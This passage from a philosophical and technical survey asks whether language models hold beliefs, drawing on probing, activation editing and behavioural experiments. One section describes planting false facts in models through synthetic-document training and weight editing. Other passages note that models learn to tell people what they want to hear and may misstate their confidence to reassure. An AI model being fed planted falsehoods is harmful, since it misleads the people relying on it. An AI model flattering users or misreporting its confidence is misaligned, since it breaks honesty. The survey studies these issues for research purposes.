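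Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that they represented a different colour on a chosen square, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. The opening position shows what such an edit should do, although in practice researchers have to wait until the network has read some moves. White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with discs on D5 and E4. Black can play C4, D3, E6 or F5. If the disc on D4 became black, C4 and D3 would be illegal because they would trap nothing. E6 and F5 would still be legal, and F6 would become legal because the white disc on E5 would lie between F6 and the black disc on D4. An edit that only disrupted the network in a general way would be very unlikely to remove exactly those two moves and add F6.

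Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were wrong less than 10% of the time when the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Earlier linear probes for black and white had done little better than chance, so the network had seemed to store the board in a complicated code.

The algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

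colour = *m* × *t*.

If the network stores *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe can only compute a score of the form *am* + *ct* + *b*. To separate black from white, the score must be positive for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No choice of *a*, *b* and *c* can do this, because the two scores in each pair add up to 2*b*, which can't be both positive and negative. A linear probe for "mine" can work because it can read *m* directly.

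The first linear probes failed because they tested for each disc's colour, while the network encoded whose disc it was. "Mine" is the researchers' label and doesn't imply that the network represents itself. The same network predicts both players' moves, and the rule for trapping discs is the same for each player.

Yuan and Søgaard re-examined the Othello case because probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. When the models were trained on the full set of nearly 24 million generated games, each one's top-ranked move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language generally didn't help and often made the models worse.

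Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that turned one model's activations into another's. After this mapping, the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. Some of the maps used no matched examples. They also found that the squares a model represented as most similar tended to be neighbours on the board. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

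Matching activations are stronger evidence that different models arrange what they learn in similar ways. But the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and the move they ranked highest was still illegal about 15% to 38% of the time. Activations can also match because they record how far the game has gone or which move came last. Yuan and Søgaard didn't edit the activations, so the evidence that a network uses its board representation still comes mainly from the earlier experiment.

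The board that Othello-GPT represents resembles the map-like representations that some philosophers take beliefs to be. Researchers can change its parts one at a time, with the right consequences for other squares, and it can be wrong. But it may not amount to a set of beliefs about the game, because the experiments reveal only one board with one use. A person who plays without looking at the board can represent the position as it is, as it would be after a move, and as a forgetful opponent thinks it is. If the network can't also suppose that D4 is black, it is hard to say what makes its state a belief and not a supposition. On an intrinsic account that requires information to be available to several processes, the represented board is closer to the count of characters that Claude uses to break lines than to a belief.

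An interpretivist has more reason to say that the network believes D4 is black. Supposing that it now thinks so lets us predict the mistakes it makes after the edit, which we wouldn't expect if we knew only that it was trained on legal games. But we could predict the same mistakes by supposing only that the network stores D4 as black, so it isn't clear that the network passes Dennett's test.

### Editing a truth direction

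Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a comparable test for truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found candidate truth directions with several methods, including difference of means. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark then asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and measured how changing its activations along a candidate direction affected the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

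Researchers can express the size of such an effect as a share of the normal difference between true and false statements. Let *D* be the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False". Then

effect = (*D* after the edit − *D* for false statements) ÷ (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

If *D* is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.9 for true ones, and an edit raises *D* for a false statement to 0.56, the effect is (0.56 + 0.8) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.8. An effect of 1 would mean that the model treated the edited false statement like a true one.

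Marks and Tegmark found that the difference-of-means direction influenced the models' verdicts more than other probes' directions did, even though the probes generalised about equally well. Fitting can tilt a probe's direction to cancel out noise, which helps the probe sort sentences but may turn the direction away from the feature the network uses. Equally accurate probes can therefore differ in how well they show what the network uses.

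The test is limited because the model only had to print a verdict. The direction might control the choice between the words "True" and "False" without affecting what the model would recommend to someone buying a record player. Herrmann and Levinstein say that nobody yet has a comprehensive test of whether a model uses a representation across different tasks, partly because nobody knows in enough detail how models produce their text.

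*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some truth directions work for every kind of statement and others only for particular kinds. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well even on sycophantic lies, which probes trained on other kinds of statement had missed. But editing along the specialised directions changed the models' behaviour more effectively than editing along the general ones. The direction that best meets the uniformity condition may therefore not be the one the network uses most.

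### Checking for consistency

A belief-like representation also has to be coherent. If a probe gives a probability of 0.95 to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and 0.27 to "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", the probabilities are incoherent because they sum to 1.22 instead of 1.

The fault may lie in the probe. Before σ turns them into probabilities, its raw scores for the two sentences, *w · x* + *b*, are 3 and −1. If the researcher lowers *b* by 1, they become 2 and −2, and

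σ(2) + σ(−2) = 0.88 + 0.12 = 1.

So the model may have been consistent. This is one reason to calibrate a probe first, so that about 80% of the sentences to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. The adjustment can't hide every contradiction, because the same value of *b* applies to every pair of sentences.

Coherence also covers what follows from a belief. Take the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, and call it *A*. Let *B* be the claim that bakers need gloves rated above 400°F. Suppose that a model gives *B* a probability of 0.9 if *A* is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability of *B* should then be

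*P(B)* = 0.9 × *P(A)* + 0.2 × (1 − *P(A)*).

If the model starts with *P(A)* = 0.05, *P(B)* should be 0.235. If researchers raise *P(A)* to 0.95 and leave everything else alone, *P(B)* should rise to 0.865. If *P(B)* stays near 0.235, they have changed one answer without changing what the model infers from it.

Davidson thought that isolated states that didn't fit together wouldn't be beliefs, so on his view a network that was inconsistent on most subjects would have none. A Fodorian could say that the network has contradictory beliefs in separate stores, as David Lewis said he once had about Nassau Street. Both can agree that a researcher who finds different answers for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" doesn't know what the network believes about the cup.

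*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (2026) tests models' consistency with multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable. It finds that size alone didn't make models more consistent by this measure, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with this extra training also made more logical errors. Holding to a view and reasoning correctly from it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities that need separate tests.

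### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false facts, including one about cakes. They then tested whether a model used a false fact in related tasks, whether it kept asserting it when challenged, and whether its activations for that fact resembled those for true statements.

Their 24 facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted older news or were false technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

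They implanted most of the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts and the researchers kept the most effective. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit, a newer method related to the one used earlier to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. For synthetic-document training, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

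| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Holds on to it when challenged | Ordinary truth probe accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often gives it up | Usually |
| Weight editing | Rarely | Poorly | Poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, except for the least plausible facts | Usually, except for the least plausible facts |

The related tasks were fairly remote from the implanted claim. A model that had read about baking at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models with the false law of gravity changed their estimates of the chance that astronomers would find planets around other stars. Weight editing often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others, like the earlier edits that worked only when the sentence stated the fact in one direction.

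Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The researchers also had a second model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. Models trained on invented documents often argued back and cited details from those documents. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, belief in six implanted facts hardly changed as the researchers increased the length of its reasoning to 1,200 tokens. In one case the model noted that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

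A model that keeps a false claim despite good arguments against it isn't obviously a better believer than one that gives it up. Helton requires believers to be able to revise their beliefs, which favours the model that gives it up. Slocum and colleagues still have a good reason to test whether a model defends a claim, because models also defend what they learned in ordinary training. When a model that was prompted to assert the claim drops it, the model returns to an answer that its weights supported all along. Its behaviour fits what Bratman calls acceptance, taking a claim for granted for a particular purpose.

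*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries a method between prompting and document training. It trains a model on documents that agree with whatever facts appear in a special section of the prompt, then supplies a new fact in that section. The model holds on to this fact better than an ordinary prompted model, but still tends to give it up when a user challenges it over several turns.

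The ordinary truth probe did not distinguish prompted models from models trained on documents. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on simple general-knowledge questions, and counted an implanted fact as a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the original truth as false. Prompted models usually passed, even though many stopped asserting the claim when challenged. A researcher who relied on the probe would have concluded that the models believed the claim.

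A single model can also act as if it believes a claim in one task but not in another. The model trained on documents stating a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it. An interpretivist may have to say that the model partly believes the law, as Schwitzgebel says of the driver who forgets that the bridge is closed. A Fodorian can look for two stored representations that different tasks retrieve.

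Slocum and colleagues then used a stricter probe to test whether the implanted facts could be distinguished from knowledge at all. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The true implanted facts were a control, because without them the probe could succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

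The stricter probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed the most plausible ones from document training: all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five that contradicted older news. The model had no earlier knowledge of the most recent events, so implanting those falsehoods was more like adding new information than replacing old information.

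A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim. The researchers found that the stricter probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected that difference. If the model treats its claim about cake temperature as a hypothesis, removing the feature for hypothetical situations should make it more confident in the claim. If its answers stay the same, the feature may be only a trace of how it learned the claim. Both an interpretivist and a defender of the intrinsic account could ignore such a trace, since it would play no part in the model's reasoning.

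### All four conditions in the same models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions to a single set of language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, then pushed the models' activations along the directions the probes found. To measure coherence, they used calibrated probes and tested probes on datasets not used to train them.

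Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was the weakest result, but it was still moderate across the models. No condition failed outright, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold, so moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief-like representations.

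The same representation also has to meet all the conditions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives some reason for caution, because a general direction could score well on uniformity while specialised directions have more effect on the answers. Mendozza and Søgaard found the most encouraging results in individual heads, which are more definite candidates than a direction in the whole residual stream. *COMPASS* finds that most heads with a readable signal have no effect on the answer, so it would help to select heads by their effects first and then check whether they are also accurate, coherent and uniform.

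Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support belief on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, a relatively undemanding form of functionalism. A psychofunctionalist would want the states to change as human beliefs do. Even someone content with a few core features of belief might also want to challenge the model, as Slocum and colleagues did. Their prompted models wrote oven code for 450°F and passed a truth probe, but often went back to 350°F after a short argument.

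## Comparing the internal finding with behaviour

A model can pass a truth probe without acting as a believer would. The prompted models, for example, passed but gave up baking at 450°F after a short argument against it. On the intrinsic account, a state counts as a belief partly because it influences choices and assertions, so researchers need to examine some of that behaviour as evidence of what the state does. On the relational account, the behaviour is itself part of what belief is.

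Both camps therefore need to know whether a model behaves as if it had a particular belief. A single odd answer can't settle this, since people also sometimes say they are sure it won't rain and then take an umbrella.

### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder look for beliefs in a model's answers, without examining its internal representations. They treat a belief as a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which each answer reflects imperfectly. If the model acts as though it has a belief, an observer should be able to estimate *z* from some of its answers and use it to predict the others.

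They gave nine models three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind:

- a patient's profile, where the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease
- a transcript of Werewolf, a party game with secret roles, where the unknown was whether a certain player was a werewolf
- a description of a survey experiment, where the unknown was which of two groups would give higher answers on average.

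Each case had 16 prompts. Three were questions about how likely the unknown was, to be answered as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

For each decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit(chance of "yes") = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*), with *b* greater than 0.

The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when *p* is 0.5, and it is the inverse of the function σ that probes use. The numbers *a* and *b* can differ from prompt to prompt, but because *b* is positive, a higher degree of belief must always make "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. Wilder makes the related point in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so the predictions have to work the way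 beliefs would make them work.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *a* and *b* on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and inferred it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. They answered "yes" more often as *z* rose, but the relationship was weak and erratic, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed value of *z*.

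The most capable models remained predictable on prompt formats or subjects that were not used to fit the statistical model. Predictions for weaker models were considerably worse. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Khurram Yamin and colleagues set a different test for stated probabilities in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). If a stated probability is the belief behind a decision, the decision shouldn't contain any further information about the truth. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 20% chance of kidney disease and recommends screening half of them. If 30% of that half have the disease and 10% of the others do, the model must have used something it left out of its stated probability. Smolin and Wilder applied this test to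 the beliefs they inferred and found only small violations in highly capable models.

### Buying and refusing a bet

Suppose that an observer infers from a model's answers that it is 70% confident that a patient has kidney disease. The observer then offers it a ticket that pays 1 if the patient has the disease and nothing otherwise. The model's expected profit is

at a price of 0.6: 0.7 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.1

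at a price of 0.8: 0.7 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.1.

So it should buy the ticket at 0.6 and refuse it at 0.8. Real models are less tidy, which is why Smolin and Wilder predict the chance of a choice. In one version of their formula, this chance depends on how far the logit of the belief is above the logit of the probability at which the model ought to switch, which here equals the price. If we multiply the difference by 5 (an invented value) and apply σ, we get

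at 0.6: σ(5 × (0.85 − 0.41)) = σ(2.2) = 0.90

at 0.8: σ(5 × (0.85 − 1.39)) = σ(−2.7) = 0.06.

If the model refused the ticket at both 0.6 and 0.8, it might still be 70% confident but dislike risk. Buying the ticket at 0.8 and refusing it at 0.6 would be much harder to explain, because no degree of belief makes the same ticket a better purchase at a higher price.

Smolin and Wilder's own bets covered only lower probabilities. The model stood to gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points or lose 1, so it should have accepted at probabilities above 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. They also rephrased each bet as an equivalent instruction to act above a certain probability, and as an equivalent statement of how much worse it would be to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm. Of the three models with detailed results, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to switching at the right probability in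 all three formats. The two weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the format, and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities, just as someone can be good at telling which of two suitcases is heavier but bad at guessing their weights in kilograms. These results show how well a model can combine what it thinks with payoffs that someone else has chosen. They don't show that any of the models wanted to win, because the points were imaginary.

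### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model can write different reasoning each time it answers the same question. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences in the reasoning.

They then tried to predict a model's decisions from its likelihood answers, and the reverse, when the two sets of answers followed different pieces of reasoning. The predictions were still better than chance, but generally less accurate than when both sets followed the same reasoning. The model's judgment about a patient evidently depends partly on its weights and partly on the reasoning it happens to write. A researcher who probes the activations before the model starts reasoning may therefore find a judgment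 that the model has dropped by the time it acts.

### Whether to start from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object to the usual way of looking for beliefs, which is to list the features of belief and search the network for a representation that has them. They argue that a claim the model merely accepts for some purpose could have the same features. It would influence the output, it might turn up across many subjects, and it would have to fit reasonably well with other things the model accepts. Telling belief from acceptance requires varying the stakes and the evidence. They think probes are too coarse for this because probes only match activations to labels such as "true" and "false".

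They want researchers to start from what models do in different settings. They suggest varying the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Their inspiration is a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who made a similar complaint about neuroscience and doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

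A better example is fish that find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers first studied the responses of these fish using signals that covered the whole body. They later watched the fish hunt and realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, while signals from prey cover a much smaller area. Experiments with these smaller signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

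Friedman and Duede also describe a study of language models by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The researchers asked models about political and moral questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as one between disposable and reusable cutlery. The researchers found, without needing to examine activations, that after the models had debated an issue or read about it, their stated opinions changed and their choices changed accordingly.

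The objection works against a probe that researchers train and use on a single kind of task, because the range of settings is too narrow, but researchers can also look inside the model across varied settings. For example, the travel assistant plans as though every connecting flight will leave late. If it really thinks the chance that a particular flight leaves late is 0.7, it should refuse a bet that costs 0.8 and pays 1 if that flight is late. Its choices would then reveal the difference between what it assumes and what it believes. A probe might reveal the same difference, if its reading were near 1 during planning and near 0.7 during the bet. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for such a probe would be a research task in itself, which makes the probe difficult to build but doesn't rule it out.

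### Imitation and saying what people want to hear

Behaviour can also fit a belief that the model doesn't have. A model that has learned how cautious doctors write could answer all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts the way a doctor who was 70% sure would. An observer would infer that the model was 70% sure, but on the intrinsic account it might only be representing what such a doctor would think.

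Training also teaches language models, as Goldstein and Levinstein put it, "to tell people what they want to hear", which creates a similar problem. A model that is 90% sure that a patient is ill might say 70% to reassure him, and a model that is 70% sure might say the same to be accurate. Chisholm's point that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs applies here too.

Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. For example, to test whether a model is trying to please the user, researchers could keep the patient's profile the same and change which diagnosis the user seems to hope for. Smolin and Wilder varied the wording and the payoffs, but their prompts gave the models little reason to think that the user wanted a particular answer. So a hidden number that represented the user's hopes might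 still matter in ordinary conversation, even though adding a second hidden number didn't improve their predictions.

A good enough imitation would pass every behavioural test. An interpretivist can accept this and say that a model which always speaks and acts like a doctor who is 70% sure is itself 70% sure. Someone who holds the intrinsic account would need to look inside the network to see whether it also represents a different answer.

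Friedman and Duede concede that what a model says and does may not match what it believes, but they argue that the cutlery result matters to anyone who uses these models, whatever the models believed. That is a good reason to study behaviour, but it leaves open whether the models were persuaded about plastics or were going along with the conversation. A researcher could look for signs of the latter by keeping the conversation in the model's context and having someone with the opposite opinion ask for the cutlery, since a model that was only going along would probably switch back.

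### Strong evidence for representations, weaker evidence for dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that it is still unclear whether the models have stable dispositions to act. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representations: internal states should carry information, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. They find evidence for all five, much of it from experiments like the one with Othello.

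The evidence about action is more mixed. One worry is that a language model can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. Models also do more than chat. In one study, models made different offers in a bargaining game when they switched roles. More recently, coding agents have broken large tasks into steps, written and tested code across several files, and changed their plans when something failed.

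A coding agent gets its goals from the user and normally starts each session with no memory of the last. Its apparent goals may also be a patchwork, because training, standing instructions and the user's request all shape them with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as different ways of pursuing one goal.

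They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model playing chess wants to win and the same model in another conversation wants to write a good poem. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people without changing its beliefs. These replies lead to different predictions about the network's internal representations. Suppose a model tells one user that a business plan is good and another that it is bad. If the first reply is right, the model's representation of the plan's prospects should differ between the two conversations, and if the second is right, it should be much the same in both.

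Smolin and Wilder's results make instability less worrying for highly capable models, at least for single decisions about a yes-or-no question. They didn't test long tasks like those of coding agents, where a model has many more chances to lose track of what it was doing.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect that people who think beliefs are inner representations will find it easier to settle whether a network has beliefs, because researchers have complete access to its internal states but relatively little evidence about its behaviour. Friedman and Duede doubt that even complete access would be enough. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether a representation can be a belief if it doesn't stably guide behaviour.

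### When the two tests disagree

Suppose researchers test a model for a particular belief in two ways. The model passes the internal test if it has a representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, even if that representation affects only some of the model's outputs. It passes the behavioural test if researchers can predict its statements and actions across varied settings by attributing the belief to it.

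| Internal test | Behavioural test | Intrinsic account | Relational account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | Good evidence of an inner belief state, especially if the behaviour depends on the representation | The model has the belief, and the representation helps to explain how |
| Passed | Failed | Either a belief that something stops the model from acting on, or information that too few processes use | No such belief, or only part of one, unless some other aim explains the behaviour |
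| Failed | Passed | Undecided, because the researchers may have missed the state or the behaviour may have another cause | The model has the belief |
| Failed | Failed | No reason to think that the model has the belief | No such belief |

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the second row. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find its way through a maze drawn in text, collect a key and unlock a door. Before the model began to reason, probes on its activations could tell with 100% accuracy whether it had the key, even in situations they hadn't been trained on. But the model often made poor moves. In three examples, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

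For each move, Okcu and colleagues calculated

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move the model made,

using the probes' estimate of what the model believed and an estimate of what it wanted, based on its past choices. When the model had to move without reasoning first, the average gap was 0.467. When it could reason first, the gap fell to 0.268. Yet the probes could identify its exact position only 13% of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 35% before. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model to act on what it represented, without giving it a clearer picture of the maze. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the estimate of what the model wanted predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, and guessing among four directions would get 25%.

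If a model passes the internal test but fails the behavioural one, a useful check is to let it reason before it acts. If its behaviour then fits the representation, the model probably had the information all along but didn't use it when choosing. The reasoning might also have produced a new belief, as it seems to have done in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, so researchers also need to change the representation directly.

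*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Gemma 3 27B. The model could answer each multiple-choice question or decline. The researchers found a direction in its activations that separated questions on which it was confident from those on which it wasn't. Pushing the activations towards high confidence made the model decline less often, and pushing them the other way had the opposite effect. However, the researchers had found the direction by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to declining, so the direction may have represented willingness to answer as well as confidence.

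A stricter test is to find the direction in one task and change it in another. In the example of the bet, researchers could use plain statements about patients to find a representation of how likely the patient is to have kidney disease, then change it while the model decides whether to buy a ticket. Raising it far enough should make the model buy at 0.8, and lowering it should make the model refuse at 0.6. If neither happens, the representation probably isn't the belief behind the bet.

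Such a failure doesn't always show that the model lacks the belief, because the researchers may have edited the wrong thing. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues edited activations during the model's reasoning, but this did little to control its next move. When they gave it a piece of reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. The model may have relied largely on the text it had written, like the agents in Smallville that kept their beliefs in a file.

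If a model passes the behavioural test and fails the internal one, researchers should first check whether the behaviour persists when they change what the user hopes to hear or which character the model is playing. If it does, they can use the behaviour to guide a new internal search, as the fish's hunting guided the search for the filter. For example, they could take two patients whose profiles differ in one important symptom, so that the model buys the ticket for one and refuses it for the other, and copy activations from one case into the other until the choice changes. This could reveal a state that a probe for a single truth direction had missed. If they found only many unrelated mechanisms, each responsible for a few of the model's choices, the two accounts could still imply different answers about whether the model believed the patient was ill.

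## Where the comparison with human believers fails

A model could pass both the internal and the behavioural test for a belief and still be unlike any human believer. It has a different history, and it may be unclear what holds the belief. It may also change its answer when someone rewords the question, and may have learned about the world only from text. Each of these differences has led some people to doubt that "belief" is the right word.

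### A history of being understood

Curry draws on Tad Zawidzki's account of human social evolution to argue that attributed beliefs evolved because people needed to understand one another. Knowing what others believe helps people decide, for example, whom to trust with a baby. Being easy to understand also helps, because people more readily trust someone whose behaviour they can follow. Zawidzki adds "mindshaping", which includes imitation, teaching, conforming to norms and telling stories about oneself. These practices make people's behaviour more alike and so easier to interpret. Better interpreters can then teach and enforce norms more effectively, which makes behaviour even easier to interpret.

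Curry compares this to the evolution of fruit. Primates' colour vision probably evolved together with the colours of the fruits they eat. The chemistry of the fruit's skin changed along the way, but looking red to primates helped the plant spread its seeds. Similarly, he argues, evolution favoured patterns of acting, thinking and feeling that other people could recognise as beliefs, whatever inner states produced them. If there are also inner belief states, they probably came much earlier, since animals had to represent their surroundings long before they had sophisticated social lives.

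Zawidzki aims this argument at philosophers who already define beliefs by their evolved functions, an approach he has doubts about. An opponent could reply that being understandable was useful only because it revealed something reliable inside. A neighbour who merely seems to believe in returning what he borrows isn't worth trusting. Zawidzki still thinks that the beliefs people attribute to one another are concrete inner causes.

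Language models have a partial counterpart to this history. They learn from text written by people who had already undergone mindshaping, much of it about what people believe. To predict this text, a model has to keep track of characters' beliefs, so the same training may teach it both to attribute beliefs and to behave like a believer. Human raters then reward answers that make sense to them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection because it keeps the weights that reduce error. Unlike mutations, changes to weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't affect whether the resulting states have functions.

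The relationship between a model and its raters is more one-sided than the one among early humans, who interpreted one another and had to live together. Someone who denied a promise he had made would lose his neighbours' trust. A rater who compares two answers usually doesn't see what the model tells anyone else, and loses nothing if it contradicts itself. Ratings therefore reward a model more directly for seeming to believe something in one answer than for continuing to believe it.

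The training history also weakens some evidence that would be good for a human. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) points out that a model trained on human text will talk about its own thoughts and feelings whether or not it has any. In one experiment at Anthropic, a Claude model running a vending machine said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

None of this shows that models have no beliefs. Someone who doesn't define beliefs by their history can treat that history as an explanation of how a model came to behave as it does. Even Curry requires only that belief attributors exist or once existed, and plenty of people attribute beliefs to models. It is harder to say whether something built to look like a believer is one. A wax apple can have a real apple's colour but not its nutritional value, so the answer depends on which of these properties belief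 is like. If it is like colour, a good enough imitation of a believer has beliefs, although Curry would want evidence from more than a short conversation.

### Network, character or conversation

A single network can run thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each, so it is unclear whether a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, belongs to the network, the character or the conversation. A human being normally has one brain, one character and one life, so this question doesn't arise.

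In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles. Users could then say that a chatbot wants or believes something, as they would of a character in a play, without taking it literally. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that role play normally requires an actor. An improviser who plays an angry man only pretends to be angry, but he really does intend to portray anger, and that intention explains the performance. One could answer that no actor is necessary, because in the Surrealists' game "exquisite corpse" each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result can make sense although nobody planned it. This comparison suits models that have learned only to predict text, which often drift from one voice to another, but it fits a modern assistant less well, because the assistant keeps roughly the same character while it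 searches the web and takes in new information.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper treats the Assistant as a candidate believer, but leaves open whether anything in the network outside this character also has goals.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for the character in the activations of three open models. The researchers had each model play 275 characters and averaged its activations for each one (method described in Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the Assistant, to roles like ghost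 and demon. During a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, the activations of Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the Assistant end of this direction.

The believer could also be the network as it runs in a single conversation. The computer is a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between machines in New York, Texas and California while each machine handles many others. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a conversation is a better one. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of it to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also passes along information that the transcript doesn't contain. In Llama 3 70B, the model's prediction at the 101st token draws on

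8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000 links,

each of which carries 128 numbers. When Claude had planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", for example, these links kept the plan available as it wrote the line. If a different model took over halfway through, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might finish with another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin think such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession.

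If the same model continues on another machine, it normally recomputes its earlier states from the transcript and gets almost exactly the same ones. Birch could take this as support, since the transcript and the weights are enough to restore those states. But a plan still guides the writing while it exists, even if a machine can reconstruct it.

A researcher can find out which candidate a representation belongs to by changing the character and the conversation separately. Suppose that a pattern marks "the earth is flat" as true while a model plays a flat-earther:

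| What the researcher changes | If the belief is the network's | If it is the character's | If it is the conversation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, same character | It remains | It remains | It disappears |
| Same conversation, new character | It remains | It disappears | It remains |
| New conversation, new character | It remains | It disappears | It disappears |

The flat-earth pattern would probably behave like a belief of the character. If a user mentions that she is allergic to nuts, that information should persist when the model changes character but not in a new conversation. The information that Paris is the capital of France should persist through nearly every change. Beckmann and Butlin also consider a character within a single conversation, whose beliefs would disappear if the researcher changed either the character or the conversation.

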